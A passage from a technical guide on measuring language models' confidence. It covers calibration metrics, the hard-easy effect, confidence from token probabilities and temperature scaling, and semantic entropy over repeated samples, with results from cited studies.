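*Rescaling confidence* (2026) uses a different correction, a ratio from psychology. The ratio compares how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones with how well the judge performs the underlying task. Cacioli used it in an earlier version of his paper and then dropped it. The ratio assumes a choice between two alternatives, and on open-ended questions it comes out near 1 whatever the model does.

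### Perfect calibration without information

The earlier model that gave all ten of its answers a confidence of 0.8 had an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5. A model can get the same two scores in any subject, along with a Brier skill of 0, by always stating its average accuracy there, which is 0.90 in subject A and 0.30 in subject B.

Using a model's average accuracy as its confidence in every answer can beat standard calibration methods on the usual measures. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) measured a pretrained image classifier's accuracy on 10,000 images and used that number as its confidence on 40,000 others. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, whereas temperature scaling reduced it only to 0.026. Accuracy stayed at 85.1% because the classifier still chose the same labels. The Brier score, calculated over all thousand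 classes, worsened from 0.227 to 0.275, while temperature scaling improved it to 0.220. They note that two early studies of language models' calibration in question answering reported only accuracy and ECE, and they advise always reporting a proper score, such as the Brier score, as well.

Reporting the true probability that each answer is right can even produce a higher measured calibration error than reporting the average accuracy for every answer. Suppose a model gives an answer a confidence of 0.70, and that is the true probability that it is right. If that answer is alone in its bin, the bin's gap is 0.30 when the answer is right and 0.70 when it is wrong. According to *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), all previously known calibration measures have this defect at any sample size.

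### Measurement errors that differ between subjects

Estimates of ECE depend on the number of questions, which often varies by subject. If a perfectly calibrated model gives ten answers with confidence 0.75, the accuracy in that bin will differ from 0.75 by 0.11 on average, by chance alone. With a hundred answers, the average difference is 0.035. ECE uses absolute differences, so these chance errors don't cancel. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) shows that the estimate is on average too high, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. A subject with few questions will therefore tend to look worse calibrated than one with many.

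Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of error directly in *ProbabilityBench*. They wrote simulations that generate short memos, for example about a company that may default on its debts, and calculated the exact probability of each outcome given the memo. They then tested a measure of calibration within subgroups, which is also what a comparison across subjects measures. Even when they used the true probabilities as the confidence, the estimated calibration error was above 0 in two of their three simulations.

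Wide bins cause the opposite error, an ECE that is too low. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.62 to 50 answers, 40 of them right, and 0.68 to another 50, 25 of them right. With a single bin from 0.60 to 0.70, mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.65, so ECE is 0. If the bin is split at 0.65, each half has a gap of 0.18, so ECE is 0.18. Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, start from the known result that ECE can't be estimated with guaranteed accuracy without assumptions about the data. Their alternative compares answers that have neighbouring confidence values, and in their tests it came closer to the true ECE than binned estimates did.

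Marking errors can be larger than any of these. Cacioli first used software that compared each answer with a list of accepted ones, and it often rejected correct answers inside longer sentences. When people checked 1,200 answers, they found that the software had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After he corrected the marking, the accuracy of Mistral, one of the four models, rose by 13 points and its AUROC fell from 0.86 to 0.79. An earlier finding, that the least accurate models had the most informative confidence, weakened on one dataset and disappeared on the other. The same fault could make a model look more overconfident in one subject than in another. Answers in law or medicine tend to be longer than the names and dates of trivia, so software of this kind would probably reject more of the correct ones.

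### Overconfidence on hard questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. A preregistered study that introduced the LifeEval test found the same effect in language models. The researchers asked 11 models released in 2024 or 2025 to answer questions and give the probability that each answer was right. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and six were ordinary chat models.

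The six question sets were yes/no questions (BoolQ), school science (SciQ), SAT reading questions, logic puzzles from the law-school admission test (LSAT), questions asking the model to judge a supplied answer (HaluEval), and LifeEval itself. Mean confidence was 88% and mean accuracy 79%. The table gives results for one chat model and one reasoning model.

| Question set | GPT-4o accuracy (%) | GPT-4o overconfidence (points) | o3 accuracy (%) | o3 overconfidence (points) |
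|---|---|---|---|---|
| School science | 96.9 | −4.9 | 98.1 | −15.4 |
| SAT reading | 93.1 | −13.7 | 97.7 | −22.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 85.3 | 8.0 | 86.1 | −3.5 |
| LifeEval | 54.6 | 5.2 | 54.3 | −0.1 |
| HaluEval | 52.1 | 24.4 | 52.1 | 1.7 |
| LSAT logic puzzles | 36.1 | 49.5 | 96.5 | −15.0 |

GPT-4o was overconfident on the logic puzzles, but o3 was underconfident on the same puzzles because it solved nearly all of them. GPT-4o's results alone don't show that logic puzzles make language models overconfident.

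Question sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so the researchers designed LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. In a typical question, the model must estimate the age at which an American man who has lived to at least 25 will die, and give the probability that its estimate falls within five years of the true age. Other questions change the sex, the starting age and the margin, with narrower margins making the question harder. The researchers used the US Social Security life table for 2022 to calculate the actual probability that each estimate falls within the margin.

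At the hardest level, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, stated confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%. The true probability rose by 82 points between these two levels, while stated confidence rose by 46.

The researchers also fitted a slope for how fast overconfidence grew as the questions became harder. The slope is 0 if confidence falls as fast as the true probability and 1 if it does not fall at all. It averaged 0.168 for the reasoning models and 0.732 for the chat models.

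The life table is public, so some models may have memorised it. An automated check found clear signs of this in 22% of the responses, mostly from reasoning models. Both the overconfidence and the hard-easy effect remained among the 4,188 responses without such signs. Few of those responses came from the reasoning models with the most signs of memorisation, so the advantage of reasoning models is less certain than the hard-easy effect.

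### Why the effect appears so easily

The hard-easy effect does not in itself show that anything is wrong with a judge. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derives the conditions under which it appears. Suppose a judge takes many tests. Let *s* be the standard deviation of accuracy from test to test, *u* the standard deviation of mean confidence, and *r* the correlation between the two. Because overconfidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, its covariance with accuracy is

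*rus* − *s*² = *s*(*ru* − *s*)

The effect appears whenever this quantity is negative. Because a correlation cannot exceed 1, this always happens when mean confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. GPT-4o meets this condition on the six question sets, where the standard deviation is 11 points for its mean confidence and 23 points for its accuracy.

Almost every judge looks overconfident on tests where their accuracy is low and underconfident on tests where it is high. This happens to someone who hurriedly answers at random, because their confidence has no relation to accuracy. It also happens to a judge who is perfectly calibrated on every question. Suppose such a judge takes tests of 20 questions, each with a 0.80 chance of a right answer, and always states 0.80 confidence. On a test where luck gives 14 right answers, accuracy is 0.70 and overconfidence (confidence minus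 accuracy) is 0.10. On a test with 18 right answers, accuracy is 0.90 and overconfidence is −0.10. The two tests were equally difficult for the judge, and the scores differed only by luck.

The same thing happens without luck if the judge cannot see what the researcher uses to sort the questions. Suppose a model is right on 90% of one kind of question and 50% of another, cannot tell them apart, and gives every answer a confidence of 0.70. If the two kinds are equally common, the model is calibrated overall, but sorting the questions by kind shows underconfidence of 0.20 on the first and overconfidence of 0.20 on the second. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* describes this effect in an ideal observer of moving dots who does not know how hard each trial is. In general, a judgement that tracks accuracy imperfectly lies closer to the average than accuracy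 does, an effect known as regression to the mean.

Some of these effects can be removed from real data. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, reviewed 130 sets of results in which people chose between two answers to general-knowledge questions. In data from their own laboratory, overconfidence fell by 0.63 for each unit increase in accuracy. They corrected for the linear dependency, which arises because chance errors in accuracy also enter overconfidence with the opposite sign, and for noise at the ends of the scale, where an error can go in only one direction. After both corrections, the slope was 0.20 with a margin of error of 0.27, so it may have been zero.

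The LifeEval result is harder to explain away. Each question states the margin, so a model can judge how hard the question is. The researchers scored each answer by its actuarial probability instead of checking it against one person's death, so luck does not affect the score. There is still noise at the bottom of the scale, but noise of the size that Juslin and colleagues estimated in people would raise a mean of 9.6% only to about 12%, far short of 34.2%. The chat models' confidence responded too little to difficulty that was evident from the question. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) reports a similar result on a graduate economics exam. Models rated the difficulty of each problem without solving it, and their ratings identified the very hardest problems but otherwise barely tracked their success.

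### Does a subject cause overconfidence?

Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, tested nine language models on three sets of factual questions and reported persistent calibration failures on questions about people. One possible explanation is that something about people, such as similar names, raises the models' confidence. Another is that the questions about people are harder, in which case equally hard questions about rivers would cause just as much overconfidence.

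Comparing questions of equal difficulty can distinguish between the two explanations. The table uses invented numbers for a model that answers 400 questions in each of two subjects.

| Questions | Contract law | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (accuracy 0.90) | 100 questions, overconfidence 0.02 | 350 questions, overconfidence 0.02 |
| Hard (accuracy 0.50) | 300 questions, overconfidence 0.26 | 50 questions, overconfidence 0.26 |
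| All | accuracy 0.60, overconfidence 0.20 | accuracy 0.85, overconfidence 0.05 |

Overall, the model is four times as overconfident in law as in trivia, but only because law has more hard questions. At each level of difficulty, it is equally overconfident in both subjects. If its overconfidence on hard questions had been 0.40 in law and 0.26 in trivia, difficulty would not explain the whole gap.

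The way benchmark questions are chosen also affects overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results on questions that researchers had picked with 35 on questions drawn at random from a defined field, such as all German cities above a certain size. Mean confidence was 0.73 in both groups, but accuracy was 0.64 on the picked questions and 0.72 on the random ones, so overconfidence was 0.09 on the picked questions and 0.01 on the random ones. When they compared only hard sets with the same accuracy, 0.65, overconfidence was still 0.10 on the picked questions and 0.05 on the random ones. They suggest that people who write quizzes favour questions for which a sensible guess is wrong. A benchmark made up only of questions that earlier models got wrong probably has the same effect on language models, and it should not be compared directly with an ordinary exam.

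Comparisons across a few subjects are also imprecise, because each subject gives only one data point. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether linguistic and internal confidence agreed more closely on easier tasks. With eight tasks, the estimated slope was 0.36, with a 95% interval from −0.84 to 1.56.

If a model states 0.80 confidence on contract law questions and is right 30% of the time, a lawyer who relies on it will make mistakes whatever the cause of the overconfidence. But knowing the cause helps predict where else it will occur. If difficulty is responsible, the model will probably be overconfident on any subject where it does badly. The growing overconfidence that Ovadia and colleagues measured in classifiers on distorted photographs can also be described as an extreme hard-easy effect, in which confidence falls much more slowly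 than accuracy.

### What to report

For each subject, a comparison of confidence should give the following.

1. **Accuracy**, with the number of questions and a check by hand of a sample of the marking. If subjects have different numbers of answer options, accuracy also needs the correction for guessing used earlier on the five-option drug questions. An accuracy of 0.40 becomes 0.20 with four options and 0.33 with ten.
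2. **Overconfidence with its sign**, because ECE hides the direction of the error.
3. **ECE**, with the number of bins, whether they have equal width or equal numbers of answers, and a 95% interval. The interval can come from a bootstrap, which draws questions at random with replacement and recalculates ECE a few thousand times. It also helps to give the ECE that a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. To find it, one marks each answer right or wrong at random, with a probability equal to its confidence, and again recalculates many times.
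4. **Brier skill** against the subject's own accuracy. A raw Brier score of 0.18 is good in a subject with an accuracy of 0.50 and bad in one with an accuracy of 0.90, where the constant average would score 0.09.
5. **AUROC**, with an interval and the number of wrong answers. In subject A above, AUROC depends on only ten wrong answers, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.57 to 0.88. In subject B, the interval runs from about 0.59 to 0.79, so the example gives no evidence that the ranking differs between the two subjects.
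6. **Overconfidence at matched difficulty**, where there are enough questions. The measure of difficulty should come from outside the test, for example from the share of other models that answer a question correctly. If researchers sort questions by whether the tested model itself got them right, the "hard" group will consist entirely of wrong answers, and any confidence above zero will count as overconfidence.

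## Reading confidence from token probabilities

Token probabilities require no extra computation, because the model already calculates them as it writes its answer. To turn them into one confidence score per answer, a researcher has to choose which tokens to count and how to combine their probabilities.

### From option letters to whole answers

Multiple-choice questions are the simplest case. The prompt lists the options with letters and ends with "Answer:", and the software reads the probability that each letter comes next. Suppose the model gives A 0.06, B 0.54, C 0.12 and D 0.08, with the other 0.20 spread over tokens such as "The". Dividing B's probability by the letters' total of 0.80 gives a confidence of 0.675 in B.

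This division can hide how little probability the letters had. If their total probability were 0.004 and B's were 0.003, B's confidence would still be 0.75. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, ran into this problem when they tested up to 20 open models on science and mathematics questions. With base models, which have had pretraining but no post-training, the 20 most likely next tokens often included none of the four letters. They therefore wrote four prompts and used the one that gave the letters the most probability.

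An answer in free text usually has several tokens, and its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it. Suppose a model names the composer of a mass as Zelenka, and its software splits the name into "Z", "elen" and "ka". If their probabilities are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, the probability of the whole name is about 0.45.

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.98, the product is only 0.018. Müller and colleagues tested a method that multiplies the confidence of each token in a long scientific answer, and its scores fell towards zero whether the answer was right or wrong.

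Length normalisation corrects for this by taking the *n*th root of the product of *n* probabilities, which is their geometric mean:

(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

For Zelenka, this is the cube root of 0.45, or 0.76. It is also 1 divided by the perplexity of the answer. Some researchers use the ordinary average, which is 0.80 here. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (Ma, Schell and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on mathematics problems and found that the geometric mean was often better calibrated, especially on hard problems, probably because a single unlikely token lowers it more.

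Neither 0.76 nor 0.80 is the probability of a particular event. The model assigned a probability of 0.5 to the token that determined the composer, and the later tokens mostly completed the spelling. If the tokenizer had split the name into six tokens, with the three extra ones at 0.99, the product would have fallen to 0.43 and the geometric mean would have risen to 0.87. Rare names usually split into more tokens than common ones, so length normalisation may raise confidence on the names the model has seen least.

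### Likely text and true answers

A token's probability measures only how likely the token is to come next, so a model may give a mistake a higher probability than its correction if people repeat the mistake more often.

A model can also give very different probabilities to different wordings of the same answer. In *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) give the example of a question about Addison, who practised for months before taking a driving test. The correct option, "devoted", had a probability of 0.04, but when they reworded it as "dedicated", the probability was 0.94. They improved calibration by translating each candidate answer into another language and back to produce several paraphrases, then adding up the paraphrases' probabilities. Another remedy is to sample several answers and group them by meaning.

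Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, argue that a model has to see the options before it chooses, since otherwise different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", compete for probability. Labelling the options with letters and having the model choose a letter avoids this problem because each option then has only one wording.

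### Early tests on new data

*Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers* (Desai and Durrett, 2020) made the first direct comparison with the older classifiers. Desai and Durrett fine-tuned two pretrained text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, on each of three tasks, then tested them on harder data for the same task. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another (trained on SNLI, tested on other genres of text), whether two sentences mean the same (trained on Quora questions, tested on tweets), and which continuation of a sentence is most plausible (trained on SWAG, tested on HellaSWAG, an adversarial set that is difficult for pretrained models). The table shows the results for RoBERTa.

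| | Sentence follows | Same meaning | Plausible continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, familiar data (%) | 91.2 | 91.1 | 82.5 |
| Accuracy, new data (%) | 78.8 | 86.7 | 41.7 |
| ECE, familiar data | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.018 |
| ECE, new data | 0.036 | 0.096 | 0.119 |
| ECE, new data, after temperature scaling | 0.015 | 0.079 | 0.112 |
| Temperature fitted on familiar data | 1.16 | 1.39 | 1.10 |
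| Best temperature for new data | 1.25 | 2.79 | 2.77 |

Expected calibration error (ECE) rose on all three tasks, as it had in image classifiers. On the tweets, accuracy fell by only 4 points while ECE rose by 7, so lost accuracy can't explain the whole rise. Pretraining still helped on two of the three tasks. On HellaSWAG, a small network without pretraining had an ECE of 0.404.

The last two rows show why temperature scaling did so little for the plausible-continuation task. The best temperature for the familiar data was 1.10, close to 1, which changes nothing. For HellaSWAG it was 2.77, but finding that value requires labelled HellaSWAG questions. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct label a probability of 0.9 instead of 1, cut ECE on HellaSWAG to 0.021 but raised it on SWAG to 0.088.

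Jiang and colleagues found that models that generate answers (T5, BART and GPT-2) were poorly calibrated even without a domain shift. Most confidences were close to 0 or 1. T5, for example, gave a probability of 1.00 to the wrong answer that respiration produces oxygen and sugar. The researchers fitted corrections on some question sets, such as school science and common sense, and tested them on others. Temperature scaling helped throughout, and so did a set of decision trees that also used the question's perplexity as a sign of unfamiliarity.

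Kadavath and colleagues got a much better result in 2022 with larger models, of up to 52 billion parameters. When the question listed the answer options with letters, the largest models were well calibrated on the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench (a large, varied collection of tests), on MMLU, and on TruthfulQA, which tries to elicit common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size. Across the BIG Bench tasks, the researchers saw no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration, whereas image classifiers become less well calibrated as distortion lowers their accuracy.

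This result is limited evidence about unfamiliar questions. The probabilities came straight from pretraining, so there was no separate calibration set for the questions to differ from, and pretraining had probably covered most of the subjects. The best results also came from prompts that included five example questions from the same task, though calibration was typically good without them.

Replacing just the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and the largest model chose that option too rarely. Letter probabilities measure how the options compare with each other, so on a question about an invented drug, the confidences still add up to 1 even though every listed side effect is wrong.

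### The effect of training on human feedback

These good results came from base models, but the public mostly uses post-trained models. One common post-training step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses and developers train the model to produce the kind people prefer. RLHF tends to concentrate probability on a few responses.

Kadavath and colleagues briefly checked the effect on their own RLHF-trained models. The models' raw probabilities were badly calibrated, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected them on three evaluations. If, for example, one of four options leads each of the others by 5 in logits, its confidence is 0.98, and a temperature of 2.5 lowers this to 0.71. Because the same temperature worked on all three, RLHF seems to have inflated confidence in much the same way on each. They warned that more intensive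 training might harm calibration in ways that no temperature could correct.

Calibration plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) show that calibration got worse after post-training. Müller and colleagues point out that the report did not examine how the probabilities themselves had changed. They examined this in open models from five families, using four multiple-choice sets, including MMLU and the graduate-level GPQA. In most families, the instruction-tuned versions (those trained to follow users' requests) put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, which they call polarisation. The Mistral models were an exception. Since the developers don't publish their training recipes, the comparison can't show which training step was responsible.

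Polarisation is worse than overconfidence. Rescaling can correct overconfidence if right answers still rank above wrong ones, but Müller and colleagues argue that it cannot help when the probabilities are all effectively 1. ECE can miss the problem if the model's accuracy is also close to 1. Rescaling worked in 2022, but for a recent model it is worth trying only after checking, with AUROC or a plot of the confidence values, that the probabilities still rank answers to some degree.

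### Reasoning before the answer

In a reasoning model, the text written before the answer changes what the answer's token probabilities measure. Suppose a model working on a word problem writes that 17 × 4 = 72, when the product is 68. In its final answer, "72" may then have a probability of 0.999, because it is almost the only natural continuation. That is the probability of the answer given reasoning that contains the mistake. Any uncertainty would have shown up earlier, in the token probabilities at the multiplication.

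Ma and colleagues measured this on three sets of mathematics problems, including GSM8K and a harder variant, GSMHard. For Qwen3-8B-Thinking, the ECE of the answer tokens was 0.042 on GSM8K, where the model was right 95.8% of the time, and 0.190 on GSMHard, where it was right 81.0% of the time. Each ECE equals 1 minus the accuracy, which is what a confidence of 1 on every answer would produce. The probabilities of the answer tokens therefore gave almost no indication that GSMHard was harder.

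Müller and colleagues found that gpt-oss and Magistral tended to settle on an option early in their reasoning and put nearly all their probability on one answer letter. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 compared several options as they reasoned. Their final probabilities were more spread out, and they were calibrated about as well as the base models or better. The apparent conflict with Ma and colleagues' result for Qwen3 on mathematics may come from differences in the tests. Müller and colleagues used a larger Qwen3 that chose among letters, while Ma and colleagues used a smaller one that wrote numbers. Probabilities that are spread out in one answer format may not be in another.

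Averaging token probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning, gives a better measure of confidence than using the answer tokens alone. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested nine open reasoning models on mathematics and factual questions. Mean expected calibration error (ECE, where lower is better) was 0.197 for the geometric mean over the whole response and 0.296 for the answer tokens. Ma and colleagues found the same advantage for every model and dataset they tried. The average token probability tends to rise during a response that ends in a right answer and fall during one that ends in a wrong answer, so small differences accumulate.

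Even so, the whole-response average barely changes on harder problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy fell from 82.4% on GSM8K to 35.0% on GSMHard, while the ECE of this average rose from 0.053 to 0.457. Mean confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE, so it was at least 0.77 on GSM8K and, if the error on GSMHard was all overconfidence, about 0.81 there. Accuracy dropped by 47 points while confidence hardly moved, much like an image classifier on distorted photographs. The ECE on GSM8K was low largely because a typical token probability happened to be close to the model's accuracy there.

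### Carrying a correction to another dataset

An operator with labelled questions from one subject can fit a correction and apply it to questions from another. Ma and colleagues tried this with temperature scaling of the answer tokens. The best temperature rose from 1.82 on GSM8K to 2.37 on GSMHard for Llama-3.1-8B, and from 3.90 to 4.48 for Qwen3-4B. The increase was between 0.4 and 0.6 for all five models.

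These seemingly small differences had large effects. The temperature fitted for Llama on GSM8K reduced its ECE on GSMHard only from 0.62 to 0.54, whereas one fitted on GSMHard itself reduced it to 0.09. The GSMHard temperature raised Llama's ECE on GSM8K from 0.17 to 0.38. Applying Qwen's temperature to Llama on GSM8K raised ECE to 0.824, which is exactly Llama's accuracy and suggests that nearly every confidence had fallen to about 0.

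The size of the vocabulary probably explains this sensitivity to temperature. Suppose a token's logit is 20 higher than that of each of 100,000 others. Its probability is 0.9998 at a temperature of 1, 0.18 at 2 and 0.0015 at 4, because the small gains of the many other tokens add up. With three other tokens, the same lead still gives 0.98 at a temperature of 4. A temperature tuned elsewhere should therefore distort the probabilities of option letters less than those of free text.

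Ma and colleagues also tried isotonic regression, which sorts answers by their raw confidence and fits a step function that never decreases. It transferred just as unevenly. Fitting it on GSM8K reduced Llama's ECE on GSMHard by 0.21, but fitting it on GSMHard increased ECE on GSM8K by 0.19. Llama is right about a third of the time on GSMHard, so the function fitted there maps a near-certain token probability to a confidence of roughly a third, which is much too low for easier questions.

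Zollo and colleagues fit the same kind of step function without labelled answers. Their method, BASC, samples two responses to each fitting question and records whether they agree. It then fits the step function to predict agreement from the first response's token probability, so a new question needs only one response. A second version fits the step function to a score it learns from the model's internal activations. The table gives mean ECE when the fitting questions came from the same dataset as the test questions, from another dataset of the same type, or from other languages.

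| Test | Raw token probability | Step function on token probability | Step function on learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, same dataset | 0.102 | 0.045 | 0.046 |
| Mathematics, other dataset | 0.101 | 0.140 | 0.095 |
| Factual questions, same dataset | 0.293 | 0.094 | 0.119 |
| Factual questions, other dataset | 0.290 | 0.180 | 0.157 |
| Mathematics, other languages | 0.135 | 0.081 | 0.076 |

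In mathematics, correcting the token probabilities more than halved ECE on familiar data but increased it on the unfamiliar dataset, where the Brier score also worsened, from 0.127 to 0.153. Zollo and colleagues suggest that the relation between token probability and agreement differs between datasets. On factual questions, the correction still helped after the shift, though less. Raw confidence on those questions was so far above accuracy that even a poorly fitted reduction improved calibration, whereas the raw mathematics scores had little room for improvement.

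*Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, a 2026 study of trained confidence estimators, moved from mathematics to factual questions and found that token probability was overconfident. Stated confidence and P(True), the probability that the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true, were overconfident to a similar degree.

Applying the BASC step function to token probabilities also did not improve the ranking of answers. On familiar data, it lowered mean ECE from 0.197 to 0.069, but AUROC fell from 0.655 to 0.647.

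### When the probabilities are not available

These methods need access that users of closed models may not have. Ma and colleagues and Müller and colleagues tested only models with public weights, and Kadavath and colleagues tested their own company's models. A provider's interface may return the probabilities of all tokens, of a few likely alternatives, or of none. This can differ between models from the same provider and can change, so it is worth checking the exact model's documentation before building a threshold on its probabilities.

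An interface that returns probabilities for the visible answer but not for the reasoning behind it can also mislead, because Ma and colleagues and Zollo and colleagues found answer tokens to be worse calibrated than reasoning tokens. BASC can work without any probabilities. When Zollo and colleagues replaced the reasoning model's activations with an embedding of the question and response from a separate small model, mean ECE on familiar data was 0.083, the same as with the activations.

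## Reading confidence from repeated samples

BASC uses agreement between two sampled responses only to correct token probabilities, but agreement among several samples can also serve directly as the confidence estimate. This method needs no labelled questions, so it doesn't depend on new questions resembling a calibration set.

### From ten answers to one number

Suppose a researcher asks a model ten times where a minor nineteenth-century botanist was born. Six answers name Uppsala, three name Lund and one names Turku. Software has to group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Uppsala" and "He was born in Uppsala". The usual test is whether each answer entails the other, given the question. The software compares each answer in turn with one member of every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

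The simplest measure of confidence is the share of the largest group, here 0.6. The most common alternative is semantic entropy. If the groups hold shares *p*₁ to *p*ₖ of the answers,

semantic entropy = −(*p*₁ ln *p*₁ + … + *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ)

For the botanist, the entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Higher entropy means lower confidence.

| How ten answers split | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
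|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 9, 1 | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.6 | 1.23 |
| All different | 0.1 | 2.30 |

Entropy reflects how widely the minority answers are spread, while the share of samples that give the most common answer is not affected by that spread. But the share lies between 0 and 1 and can be compared directly with accuracy, whereas entropy can only rank answers unless it is converted into a probability. Most research on sampling reports entropy and AUROC, so there is much more evidence about ranking than about calibration.

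Entropy and the share of samples that give the most common answer both compare a model's answers only with one another. If all ten samples give the same wrong name, the entropy is 0 and the share is 1, just as if all ten were right.

When token probabilities are available, the software can add up the probabilities of the wordings in each group instead of counting answers. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) gives an example in which a model assigns "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 when each wording counts separately and 0.33 when the two Paris answers are grouped. Grouping is another way to handle wordings that compete for probability, a problem Kadavath and colleagues avoided by using option letters.

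### The first tests

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy and tested it on OPT, a family of base models from 2022. They sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA) and about 8,000 questions on a supplied passage (CoQA). For the largest model, with 30 billion parameters, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 different meanings when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

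The best-known test is in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). It used six chat models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, and 400 test questions from each of five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, biomedicine, Google searches and school mathematics. Mean AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.698 for a version of P(True) that showed the model its own samples before it judged an answer, 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning, and 0.687 for a probe trained on the model's activations.

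The probe did worse when its training questions came from a different dataset than the test questions. Semantic entropy uses no training questions, so this kind of shift cannot affect it. But the models' training data probably included plenty about all five subjects, so this is evidence about questions that are new to the detector rather than to the model.

In a smaller test on less familiar subjects, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online, and extracted 150 factual claims. For each claim, software wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Entropy over these answers and the original claim separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true. P(True) did slightly better than entropy once the system had discarded the least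 certain fifth of the claims.

The method is designed to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. It is not meant to detect errors that a model makes consistently because of misconceptions in its training data, systematic faults in its reasoning, or training that rewarded a false answer. Their AUROC figures still count every wrong answer, so they regard 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations.

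### Newer models and longer answers

The lead over simpler methods has shrunk on later models. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar comparison on Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 in *SeSE*. Their own method, also called SeSE, arranges the sampled answers in a hierarchy of meanings instead of separate groups. The table gives AUROC averaged over five question sets.

| Model | Semantic entropy | P(True) | Probe | SeSE |
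|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3, 30B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

Semantic entropy beat P(True) on only one of the four models. It did better on paragraphs that DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote about subjects with Wikipedia pages, where its AUROC for individual claims was 0.78 to 0.85, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for P(True).

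Part of the decline may come from longer answers. Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (*Beyond Semantic Entropy*, 2025) found that answers averaged 4.1 words for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.3 for Llama 2 7B. On one question set, the rank correlation between answer length and number of groups was 0.83. Longer answers contain more details that can differ, and in the extreme case all ten answers to every question form separate groups. Entropy is then 2.30 for every question, so it cannot rank the questions. To fix this, they measure how similar the answers are, as SeSE does, instead of sorting them into groups.

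### Which unfamiliar questions scatter the samples

When a model lacks a fact and several answers are about equally plausible, it spreads its probability over them at the word that decides the answer, so each sample may give a different one. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, LLaMA 2 Chat 70B variously described STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids, as regulating a growth pathway, the cell's internal skeleton, the shuffling of genes in reproductive cells, and the breakdown of fats.

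Repeated samples tend to give the same wrong answer when that answer is much more probable than any other. If its probability is 0.95, all ten of ten samples will give it about 60% of the time, but at 0.7 this happens only about 3% of the time. A model may favour a wrong answer because the mistake was common in its training data, or because the answer was true when those data ended. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi, 2026) gives an invented example in which nine of ten samples name Sydney as the capital of Australia.

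The wording of a question can also suggest one answer to a model that was never trained on the fact. A model asked ten times for the nationality of a botanist with a plainly Finnish name might answer "Finnish" every time. If the botanist was Swedish, every sample is wrong and the entropy is 0. If asked where the same botanist was born, the model would probably name several Finnish towns. It is guessing in both cases, but only the birthplace answers vary enough to show it. Samples about invented names can likewise agree or vary, depending on whether the question suggests one answer.

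Post-training probably makes repeated samples agree more often. In the polarised models that Müller and colleagues found, ten samples of an option letter would almost always agree.

### Does entropy miss a lack of knowledge?

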